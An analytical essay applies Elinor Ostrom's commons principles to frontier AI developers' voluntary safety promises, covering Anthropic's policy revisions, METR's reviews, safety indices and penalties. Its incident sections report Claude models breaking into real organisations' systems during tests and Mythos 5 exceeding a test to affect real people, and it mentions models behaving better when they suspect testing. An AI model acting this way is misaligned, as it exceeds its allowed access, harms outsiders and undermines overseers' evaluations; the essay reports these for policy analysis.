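Ostrom expected users to change their rules as they learned, so revising a rule is not by itself a sign of bad faith. One way to tell adapting a rule from abandoning it is to check whether it still applies in the situation it was written to handle.

Anthropic's October 2024 revision is a borderline pass. The company disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days past the three-month interval its policy allowed. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed and lower-quality testing. The duty to test remained, and Anthropic published both the breach and the reason for the change, though loosening a rule just after breaking it looks suspicious.

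Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, went much further. The original policy assigned required safeguards to each level of capability. PC Gamer quotes its commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstripped Anthropic's ability to follow its safety procedures. Version 3.0 replaced that obligation with detailed safety goals, reports that quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models, and a process for outside review.

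Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Its central argument, quoted in Shapero (2026), *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could be less safe. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new system allowed flexible responses instead of binding the company in advance.

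Critics answered that the promise had been meant for exactly this situation. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that such commitments from any AI company were worthless. It also raises the question of why anyone else should make this promise if Anthropic could not keep it. The comparison with Odysseus supports the critics. He had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to be released when he heard the Sirens. A company that promises to pause should likewise expect the promise to be most inconvenient when its rivals are moving quickly.

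By this test, Anthropic abandoned the rule, though it did not give up restraint altogether. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it did so. But rivals can rely less on a voluntary delay after the fact than on a promise made in advance. On Levi's account, people keep to a rule because they believe others will, and nobody can form that belief about a decision a company has not yet made.

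Ostrom's work also supports part of Anthropic's reasoning. The irrigators she studied made conditional commitments. They agreed not to steal water as long as most of their neighbours complied too, and they hired guards to check. An unconditional promise by one developer was always unusual. The natural replacement would have been a promise to pause if the others did, with a common threshold and a way to verify compliance.

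The other two frameworks contain less helpful conditions. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Each condition is understandable on its own, but together they mean that if one developer releases a dangerous model without good safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, Google DeepMind may set aside its protocols, and Anthropic no longer has to pause.

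## Who checks whether promises are kept

A promise that depends on what rivals do is of little use to a company that cannot see what they are doing. Ostrom's fourth principle addresses this by calling for monitors who answer to the resource's users and watch both the users' conduct and the state of the resource. In the cases that Cox and colleagues coded, accountable monitors were one of the clearest differences between successes and failures, so whom monitors answer to matters at least as much as whether they exist.

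### Why AI is harder to watch than water

A farmer waiting for water in Valencia could watch his neighbour's gate with almost no effort. Checking an AI developer is harder because it requires information the developer has good reasons to keep secret. To confirm that a developer has delayed a training run, for instance, an inspector would need records of its computing use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company cannot publish for commercial reasons, and adds that some safety information would help malicious actors. Engineers at rival companies are probably among the best qualified to inspect a developer, but they are also the people it would be least willing to give access.

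Unreleased models are even harder to monitor, because rivals cannot buy access to test them, as they can with models on sale, and may not know they exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an unreleased model that it calls only "Model 2".

Even full access would leave room for argument, because experts disagree about what the measurements mean, whereas farmers who share a canal can see whether a gate is open. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on tests of alignment, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra concludes that companies' claims about safety are currently too imprecise for anyone to verify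 or disprove.

Poor monitoring also makes cheating harder to deter. In the five-firm game, a penalty of more than 2 was enough when it was certain to be applied. If the other firms catch a breach only with probability *p*, the penalty has to exceed 2/*p*, which is 4 if they catch half of all breaches and 20 if they catch one in ten.

### What FMF members tell one another

The obvious place for developers to watch each other is the FMF, whose members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the exchange is voluntary, narrow in scope and open only to members. It covers:

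- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in what a model learns from)
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including who is behind the attempts and how they work
- capabilities of concern, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and the ability to act autonomously.

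Reports of vulnerabilities and threats are mostly about attackers. Members learn more about each other from reports of capabilities of concern, because a company that reports one is telling its rivals that it has a dangerous model. Those rivals could then ask what safeguards it has put in place, but the company isn't obliged to answer, or to report the capability at all.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, which describes the FMF's first year of results, reports that members successfully exchanged every kind of information on the list, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for handling questions about biology and computer security that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. It planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside the FMF. The update gives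 neither the number of reports members made nor the names of the companies that made them, so an outsider cannot tell whether one member supplies most of the information and the rest mainly read it.

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum added an issue brief on information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Like the rest of its guidance, the brief does not bind members.

In its announcements about the exchange, the FMF has not given anyone the job of checking whether members follow their own safety frameworks, or even whether they report what the agreement covers. Members warn one another about shared threats, which is useful but does not involve inspecting one another's safeguards. In Ostrom's terms, pooling knowledge helps with provision but does little for the appropriation problem. This is an inference from the FMF's own descriptions, and members may ask one another harder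 questions in private than they admit in public.

There is some reason to doubt that frontier AI developers check whether their competitors keep their promises. Cotra writes that people have tried sharing safety evidence privately between companies and found it very difficult, because detailed exchanges with competitors are socially and legally awkward. Developers learn about each other's work mainly from publications, which rarely give enough detail for another company to copy a method.

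### Scores based on published documents

Since developers do not check each other, academics and campaigners have done most of the systematic checking by reading what the companies publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined all 16 companies that signed the 2023 promises. They took 30 specific undertakings word for word from the eight promises. They then searched for documents each company had released by the end of 2024, and gave the company a 1 for each undertaking the documents showed it had fulfilled and a 0 for each of the others.

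The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over half.

A score of 0 in this study can mean either that the company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing the evidence. A company that carried out 25 of the 30 undertakings but documented only 16 would score 53 per cent, although it had carried out 83 per cent. The low scores for security are especially hard to interpret, because a company has good reason not to describe how it detects spies among its staff, and several of the 16 companies studied mostly use models made by others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and point out that only one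 of the eight promises required the companies to publish anything. They still think it fair to score public promises on public evidence, and recommend that future promises require each company to report within months on what it has done.

The scores may also be too high. Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own accounts, so a company that overstates its security programme still gets the point. The score is a reliable minimum for the share of promises a company has kept only if the company's documents are accurate, and nobody has checked them.

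The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators that ranged from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded each company against absolute standards, on the American scale where an A is worth 4.0. The last two columns below combine the institute's findings with the list of companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

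| Company | Grade | Answered the institute's survey | Signed at Seoul | Has published a full safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D− (0.88) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | No | No | No |
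| xAI | F (0.65) | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | No | Yes | No |

The table gives a rough count of compliance with the Seoul commitments. Seven of the nine companies had promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and 16 months after that deadline five had done so. The count leaves out 13 of the 20 signatories, and publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise. The reviewers found that some published frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. They also criticised xAI for having no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

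The institute's survey only partly solves the problem of disclosure, because it too relies on what companies say about themselves. The five companies that answered it are also the five with the highest grades. Safer companies may be more willing to answer questions, but the institute also grades openness, and one of its indicators is whether a company took part in the survey. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the six members of the FMF had the six highest scores. Joining may have made them more careful, or the FMF may have attracted large companies with the resources to write a lot of documents.

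A company can also improve its score on any measure of promise-keeping by promising less. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. A monitor who compared each company only with its current policy would miss these changes. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the 2023 text, and the institute avoided it by using absolute standards, but an auditor hired to check compliance with a company's current rules might not.

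### METR's access to Anthropic

An evaluator inside a company can see what the scoring studies miss. METR, a non-profit, has come closest to this role through a series of reviews of Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) examined the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The evidence included a survey of how staff used the models, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

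In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the claim in Anthropic's August report that misaligned models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

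METR based this relatively light review entirely on the internal version of the risk report. Even so, examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is direct evidence, from one company at least, that a judgement based on published documents can be too favourable. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

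By then, Anthropic had already announced much deeper access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same use of internal systems as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. METR staff published their first results on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders would not otherwise hear about this kind of disagreement, because each company judges its own thresholds.

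METR had deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still give its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The table compares these terms with those of the October review and of METR (2026), a short evaluation of the model Mythos 5.1 before its release.

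| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1 (September) | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Review of misalignment risk (October) | The internal version of the August risk report | Veto or redact; it did neither |
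| Assessment of automated research (November) | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |

METR had seen far more by November than in October, but its readers had to take more on trust. Anthropic said the redactions withheld information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a respectable reason, since speeding up rivals could increase the danger. But in Ostrom's cases, the other users most needed to know what a monitor had found, because they were deciding whether to keep obeying the rules. The equivalent users here are the other AI developers, the group Anthropic most wants to keep the evidence from.

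Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can reach their own conclusions. She argues that this would also show which evaluators are competent, and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. If evaluators publish only an overall judgement, a thorough investigation and a careless one look much the same.

### Whether METR is independent

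Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away whatever authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of the companies' employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

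There are also reasons to accept evaluators who have social ties to the developers they assess. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and METR did its September evaluation without pay. METR has also published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. The guards Ostrom studied knew the farmers they watched. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked together, so a rule against all social ties might leave nobody qualified.

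The objection about authority is harder to answer. A ditch-rider in Valencia worked for a syndic elected by all the farmers on the canal, so a farmer who resented being watched could not dismiss the ditch-rider. METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic's trustees must approve the company's choice of reviewers for its risk reports, which helps, but the trustees are part of Anthropic's structure. The other developers have no say. The auditors promised in the Joint Commitment will have a similar weakness, since each company hires its own.

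METR's work has once looked more like that of a shared guard. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. If METR repeated the assessment regularly and the companies could not withdraw, each would know that its rivals were under the same scrutiny. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing access, partly so that they could check whether it was keeping its commitments. Anthropic promised to do so without waiting for the others.

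Monitoring of conduct is therefore better developed at Anthropic than the written agreements suggest. It still falls short of Ostrom's principle because METR does not answer to the other developers. It also falls short of Stern's stricter version because METR does not answer to the public. Nuclear operators send inspectors to one another's plants, but frontier AI developers have not agreed to anything similar.

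### Accidents that companies report themselves

Where outsiders cannot look, the public depends on companies to report their own failures voluntarily, except where a law now requires it. Anthropic's 2026 disclosures show how much a willing company can find and how easily it can miss something. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in each test. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet.

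An earlier search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, roughly 2 per cent, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

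The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months at a company that was looking for such incidents, and it came to light partly because an outsider was due to see the records. The larger search is reassuring, but a model from the family under investigation did most of the reading. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a reader with an interest in cybersecurity, Anthropic disclosed a similar lapse involving biological and chemical weapons, a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that catch dangerous requests.

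A company that reports an accident also gets to explain it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that Anthropic wrote to Congress calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this, and its September assessment found the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though they had not tried to hide what they did. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

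Britain's AI Security Institute made a fifth case public, so Anthropic did not control when the news came out or how the first account described it. The institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, this time with internet access switched on deliberately. In nine of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October.

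Candour can also be a disadvantage, because a company that searches 481 million transcripts will probably find more failures than one that searches none, and may look more dangerous as a result. *Anthropic Risk Report*, another post on Mowshowitz's blog, welcomes the disclosures in the August report, presuming that Anthropic has not silently left out anything worse. Readers must presume the same of every company that reports its own accidents, whereas the guards and farmers of Castellón accused other people.

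### Watching the resource itself

Ostrom's monitors also checked the condition of the pasture or the canal. Pollsters can similarly measure public trust in AI developers, but the margin of safety against a catastrophe is far harder to observe. The nearest substitute is to measure what the models can do and how they behave, which is getting harder as they improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to speeding up AI research are becoming harder to measure.

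Once models get nearly everything right on a test, the test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have become saturated in this way. A model may also realise it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

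Better access doesn't remove these difficulties. METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about how to put it together. A shared meadow is easier to monitor because villagers can count the cows and look at the grass, even if they disagree about how many cows it can feed.

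Even a settled assessment of one company's risk would leave the total risk across companies unknown. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" between its first and second risk reports. Another company might also rate the risk from its own models "low", but the two ratings can't be added to work out how much of the safety margin the companies have used together.

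## Penalties for broken promises and ways to settle disputes

A monitor's report changes little if nobody acts on it. Ostrom's fifth principle calls for graduated sanctions, which start small. Her sixth calls for quick, low-cost, local ways to settle disputes, including disputes over whether anybody broke a rule.

### Why the first penalty should be small

A farmer in Castellón who was fined a few pennies for taking water out of turn learned that someone had seen him. His neighbours learned that the guards were doing their job, so they had less reason to fear that others were stealing while they waited. If the guard had made a mistake, or the farmer had lost track of the rota, the small fine did little harm.

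Game theorists often assume a far harsher punishment, the grim trigger, in which a single breach ends cooperation for good. It deters cheating well if monitors never make mistakes. But suppose each of five honest firms has a 5 per cent risk of being falsely accused in each round. The chance that none is accused in a given round is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, so on average the agreement collapses in the fourth or fifth round without anyone having cheated. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) argues that graduated penalties cope better with such errors, because a mild early penalty gives the offender a warning and a chance to change course before the agreement breaks down.

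In formal models, the penalty usually depends on a count of past breaches. Harré gives each player such a counter and suggests lowering it over time, so that the group eventually forgets a first mistake. A count distinguishes honest firms from cheats far better than a single accusation. The table uses invented error rates over ten rounds.

| Firm | At least one guilty finding | At least three |
|---|---|---|
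| Honest, with a 5 per cent risk of a false finding each round | 40% | 1% |
| Always cheats, and monitors catch half of all breaches | 99.9% | 95% |
| Always cheats, and monitors catch one breach in ten | 65% | 7% |

If the heavy penalty came with the first finding, 40 per cent of honest firms would suffer it. If it came with the third, about 1 per cent of them would, and 95 per cent of habitual cheats would still get it if monitors caught half of all breaches. If monitors caught only one in ten, most cheats would get through all ten rounds without a third finding.

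### Promises and fines in the laboratory

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested promises and punishments separately and together. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that promises were only words unless someone had the power to enforce them. In each round, eight people divided their tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool, which paid less per token the more the group put in. After ten rounds without talking, some groups could talk before every round, others could pay a small fee to fine another player, and others had one discussion and then the power to fine.

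*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports results for groups whose members had 25 tokens each. A score below zero means the group put so much into the pool that it would have done better by putting in nothing.

| Rules | Share of the maximum return | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking and no fines | −3% | No fines |
| Talking before every round | 62% | No fines |
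| Fines without talking | 39% | Gains wiped out |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |
| Groups that agreed on their own fines | 93% | About 90% |

Talking produced much of the cooperation, although nobody could enforce the players' promises. Players learned only the group's total after each round, so they could not tell who had cheated, but a complaint that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make the cheater comply again. Scolding worked less well when cheating was more profitable. Players with 10 tokens each broke their word in 5 per cent of decisions and earned nearly the maximum, while those with 25 broke it in 13 per cent.

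Fines were mostly wasteful when players could not talk to each other. Players punished too much, and a few who had been fined took revenge on people they suspected of fining them. In a later and more complicated experiment, Ostrom and other researchers again found that talking improved the harvest and that costly fines did not.

The best result came from players who had taken part in the earlier experiments and could decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four of six groups reached an agreement, and their members broke it 4 per cent of the time. The two groups that did not agree earned 56 per cent of the maximum and cheated 42 per cent of the time. Six groups is a very small sample, and the four that agreed may have been more cooperative from the start.

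Frontier AI developers most resemble the groups that could talk but could not fine each other. They meet and make promises, but they cannot penalize each other for breaking them. They also have a strong temptation to cheat, and they know less than the players did, because no one regularly reports the industry's total risk to them.

None of these treatments compared a graduated penalty with a flat one. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) compared them in a simulation of 2,500 players, who contributed to a common pot in groups of four and could pay to punish one another. Strict punishers imposed a full penalty on anyone who gave less than a threshold and almost none on anyone who gave more, while graduated punishers imposed a larger penalty the less a player had given. Players with low scores were more likely to die and be replaced by the offspring of others. Graduated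 punishment produced more cooperation than strict punishment when players met strangers, but less when they kept meeting the same neighbours.

A handful of developers who deal with one another year after year look more like neighbours than strangers, so this result does not support treating them gently. But the simulated punishers saw exactly what everyone had contributed, which removes the main reason for a small first penalty, that the monitor may be wrong. They also set punishments by the size of the shortfall alone, ignoring earlier offences. The case for graduated sanctions among AI developers therefore depends mainly on how often monitors make mistakes.

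### How accurate accusations have to be

The five-firm game can show how much those mistakes matter. Each firm earns 2 when all five comply, and a firm that cheats gains 2 more. Suppose monitors find a cheating firm guilty with probability *p* and an honest firm guilty with probability *q*, and a firm found guilty loses *s*. Cheating then raises a firm's expected penalty by (*p* − *q*)*s*, so complying is at least as good as cheating when (*p* − *q*)*s* is 2 or more.

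If monitors catch half of all breaches and wrongly accuse an honest firm 5 per cent of the time, the penalty has to be at least 2/0.45, or about 4.4. An honest firm expects to lose 5 per cent of that, about 0.22, and keeps most of its gain from cooperation. If monitors catch only one breach in ten, with the same rate of false accusations, the penalty has to be at least 2/0.05, or 40. An honest firm then expects to lose 2, which is everything it gains when all five firms cooperate.

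Under the smallest penalty that deters cheating, an honest firm's expected loss is 2*q*/(*p* − *q*), where *p* is the chance that monitors catch a cheat and *q* is the chance that they accuse an innocent firm. This loss stays below 2 only if *p* is more than twice *q*. If it isn't, a smaller penalty fails to deter cheating and a larger one increases the honest firm's expected loss further, so harsh penalties cannot make up for weak monitoring.

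This calculation assumes that the money from fines leaves the group. If the firms shared it instead, honest firms would on average recover what they paid, but every firm would profit whenever a rival was convicted. A firm can also resign from a voluntary body, so it will pay a fine of 40 only if leaving would cost it more.

### The penalties that exist

Frontier developers have not announced fines or any other formal penalties in their agreements with one another, but a company that breaks a promise can still suffer for it.

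| Penalty | Who imposes it | Does it rise in steps? | Has it changed conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Journalists, campaigners and outside experts | No; it depends on how much attention a story gets | Sometimes, where the change was cheap |
| Resignation | Employees | Only if more people leave | Unclear, though one group of leavers founded a rival |
| Lost customers and investors | Buyers and shareholders | With the number who leave, which may not reflect the offence | Hard to separate from price and quality |
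| Expulsion | Other members of an industry body | No; a company is in or out | The FMF has announced no expulsions |

Criticism of one company can change another's conduct. According to a critic's account summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic had severance agreements that barred departing staff from criticising the company or disclosing the agreement, and it dropped them only after the public criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. If that account is right, Anthropic changed its conduct because it saw what had happened to a rival, which is how a visible penalty should work in a commons. But the change was a small concession compared with delaying a model.

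Resignations show employees' concern more reliably than they change companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from interviews with former employees, that Anthropic began with seven people who left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Their departure added another competitor to the race. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over similar concerns, and his departure was reported worldwide. Anthropic delayed a training run two months later, but no public evidence connects the two events.

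Expulsion is the only penalty in the table that other developers could impose, but it is a poor first penalty. A company that leaves the FMF stops receiving warnings about threats but can go on training models. Members would also have to consider the legal limits on collective boycotts. In Ostrom's commons, the users or people who answered to them imposed most penalties, which could start with something as small as a gift of sake.

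Adding formal penalties would probably weaken the informal ones a little. In Kube's laboratory experiment, reported in *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement*, mild legal penalties partly replaced the punishments people imposed on one another, but compliance still rose and enforcement cost less. A modest official penalty for AI developers could therefore be worth having even if journalists and campaigners then gave them somewhat less attention.

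### Mistral's safety framework and the bans on military work

Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but had still not published a full one by June 2026. The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral the lowest grade in its index. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral replied that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. It added that it is also risky to let a few companies decide privately what is safe for everyone else.

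This reply has some merit, since a developer that releases its weights cannot control what its customers do with them. But Mistral can publish a framework whether or not its weights are open, and it had promised to. It received a bad grade and some press coverage for missing the deadline, but still had not published the framework by June. In November, Stanciuc listed Mistral among the companies signing the Paris Call, so it could still make new promises despite the unkept one. Under a graduated scheme, Mistral might have received a private reminder in March 2025 and a public notice that summer, and later had any new promise refused until it kept the old one.

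Bans on military use failed in a different way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all prohibited military applications, but gradually reversed these policies between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence partnerships. Criticism did not stop any of them. The companies had set the policies themselves and were entitled to change them, and many people think that elected governments should have access to the best AI.

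Informal penalties depend heavily on comparison between companies. A company that abandons a standard alone looks worse than its rivals, and customers or recruits who care about the standard can choose a rival instead. Once most companies have abandoned the standard, doing so looks normal. As with Levi's taxpayers, a shared promise is easiest to defend while only one company has broken it.

### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

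The best-known attempt to punish a frontier developer for weakening its promises was *The MisAnthropic Statement*, released on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI that it says could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It said that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

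Its signatories disagree about many things. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes them as a rare coalition. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Nate Soares, who heads an institute that warns of human extinction from AI. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also names Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development who is better known as Beff Jezos.

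The charge is partly well founded, because Anthropic did replace its promise to pause with weaker goals in February 2026. "Quietly" is harder to defend, since the company published the new policy and its reasons. As for the verdict, Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, but a company can get the highest grade without being safe.

As a penalty, the statement is the opposite of the graduated sanctions Ostrom described. It gives a final judgement and doesn't name anything Anthropic could do to get it reversed. The signatories would have had trouble agreeing on such a step, since some want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up.

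It also fell on the company that claimed the most. The statement says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic because only it presents itself as a safety company. That could teach other developers to promise less. DeepSeek, which made no promise at Seoul and received an F, faced no comparable campaign. The signatories could answer that a reputation for safety is valuable, and that when a company earns trust with promises and later weakens them, everyone else's promises become less believable. Both effects are probably real. A penalty for the breach itself, applied to every company that made the same promise, would protect trust with less risk of discouraging promises.

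Little evidence suggests that the statement changed what Anthropic does. The company's market value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading to closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, but share prices move for many reasons. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision and wanted companies to compete on safety. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run, but he had been calling for a slowdown since September, so the statement may have had no influence on the decision.

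The campaign may have more effect on Anthropic's relations with people who used to defend it. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, as saying that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Anthropic recruits many of its staff from that community, so worse relations with it could harm the company, though only over several years.

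### When the first offence could be the worst

Starting with a small penalty seems absurd if the first offence could kill millions of people, because a fine would come too late to protect anyone and there would be no second offence to punish. Threatening harsher penalties would not solve the problem either, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If the possible harm is much greater than that, even certain bankruptcy is too small a penalty to make the company take enough care.

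Defenders of graduated sanctions can reply that a company usually has many chances to break smaller rules before it causes a disaster. It can test a model late, leave an incident unreported or fail to hire an auditor. In 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late. A graduated scheme would have recorded the lapse, imposed little or no penalty, and increased the penalty for the next one. Harré adds that players who think ahead will avoid even lightly punished breaches, because each one increases the penalty for the next. Under Ostrom's principle, penalties also depend on how serious the breach is, so a company that secretly trained a model past an agreed danger threshold could face a heavy penalty the first time.

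This reply is convincing to the extent that careless procedure predicts dangerous conduct, but nobody has shown how closely the two are connected for AI. A company can meet every deadline and still build a model it cannot control. When Anthropic's models broke into real systems, one cause was an unnoticed set-up mistake, so there may have been no earlier breach to punish.

Somebody needs the power to refuse permission before a company takes a step it cannot undo, such as releasing a model's weights. Penalties still have a role, because a company that skips this check has broken a procedure, and others can punish that breach before any harm occurs. But the present agreements give nobody outside the company the power to refuse.

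### Who decides whether a company broke its word

Frontier AI developers have no equivalent of Valencia's water court, so nobody has the authority to settle disagreements about their promises. METR and Anthropic disagree about whether the company's models may have crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic and its critics disagree about whether it broke its word by dropping the promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute and Mistral disagree about how to judge open models. In each case, both sides have published their views, but the dispute remains unresolved.

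The Joint Commitment provides a limited way to settle disputes, in that each company's independent board committee could resolve disagreements between managers and auditors. This could be quick and cheap, but the committee belongs to one of the parties. It also offers nothing to a rival, a user or a member of the public who thinks the company has broken a promise. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a path towards self-regulation but says that it leaves questions unanswered, including who would rule on an alleged breach.

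SAFA is meant to write common standards, so it could also become a place to settle disputes, but hearing complaints is not among its reported functions.

Developers could set up a standing panel modelled on the Valencia court. Each company would nominate a member, and the accused company's nominee would step aside, as the syndic of the canal involved does. The panel could judge each company by its own published framework, just as the syndics apply each canal's own rules, so it could begin work before common thresholds exist. The main obstacle is secrecy, because the farmers argue in public but a developer would resist showing rivals its training records. Independent specialists could review the evidence in confidence and publish their decision, but readers would have to trust them, as they already have to trust METR where Anthropic has redacted its evidence.

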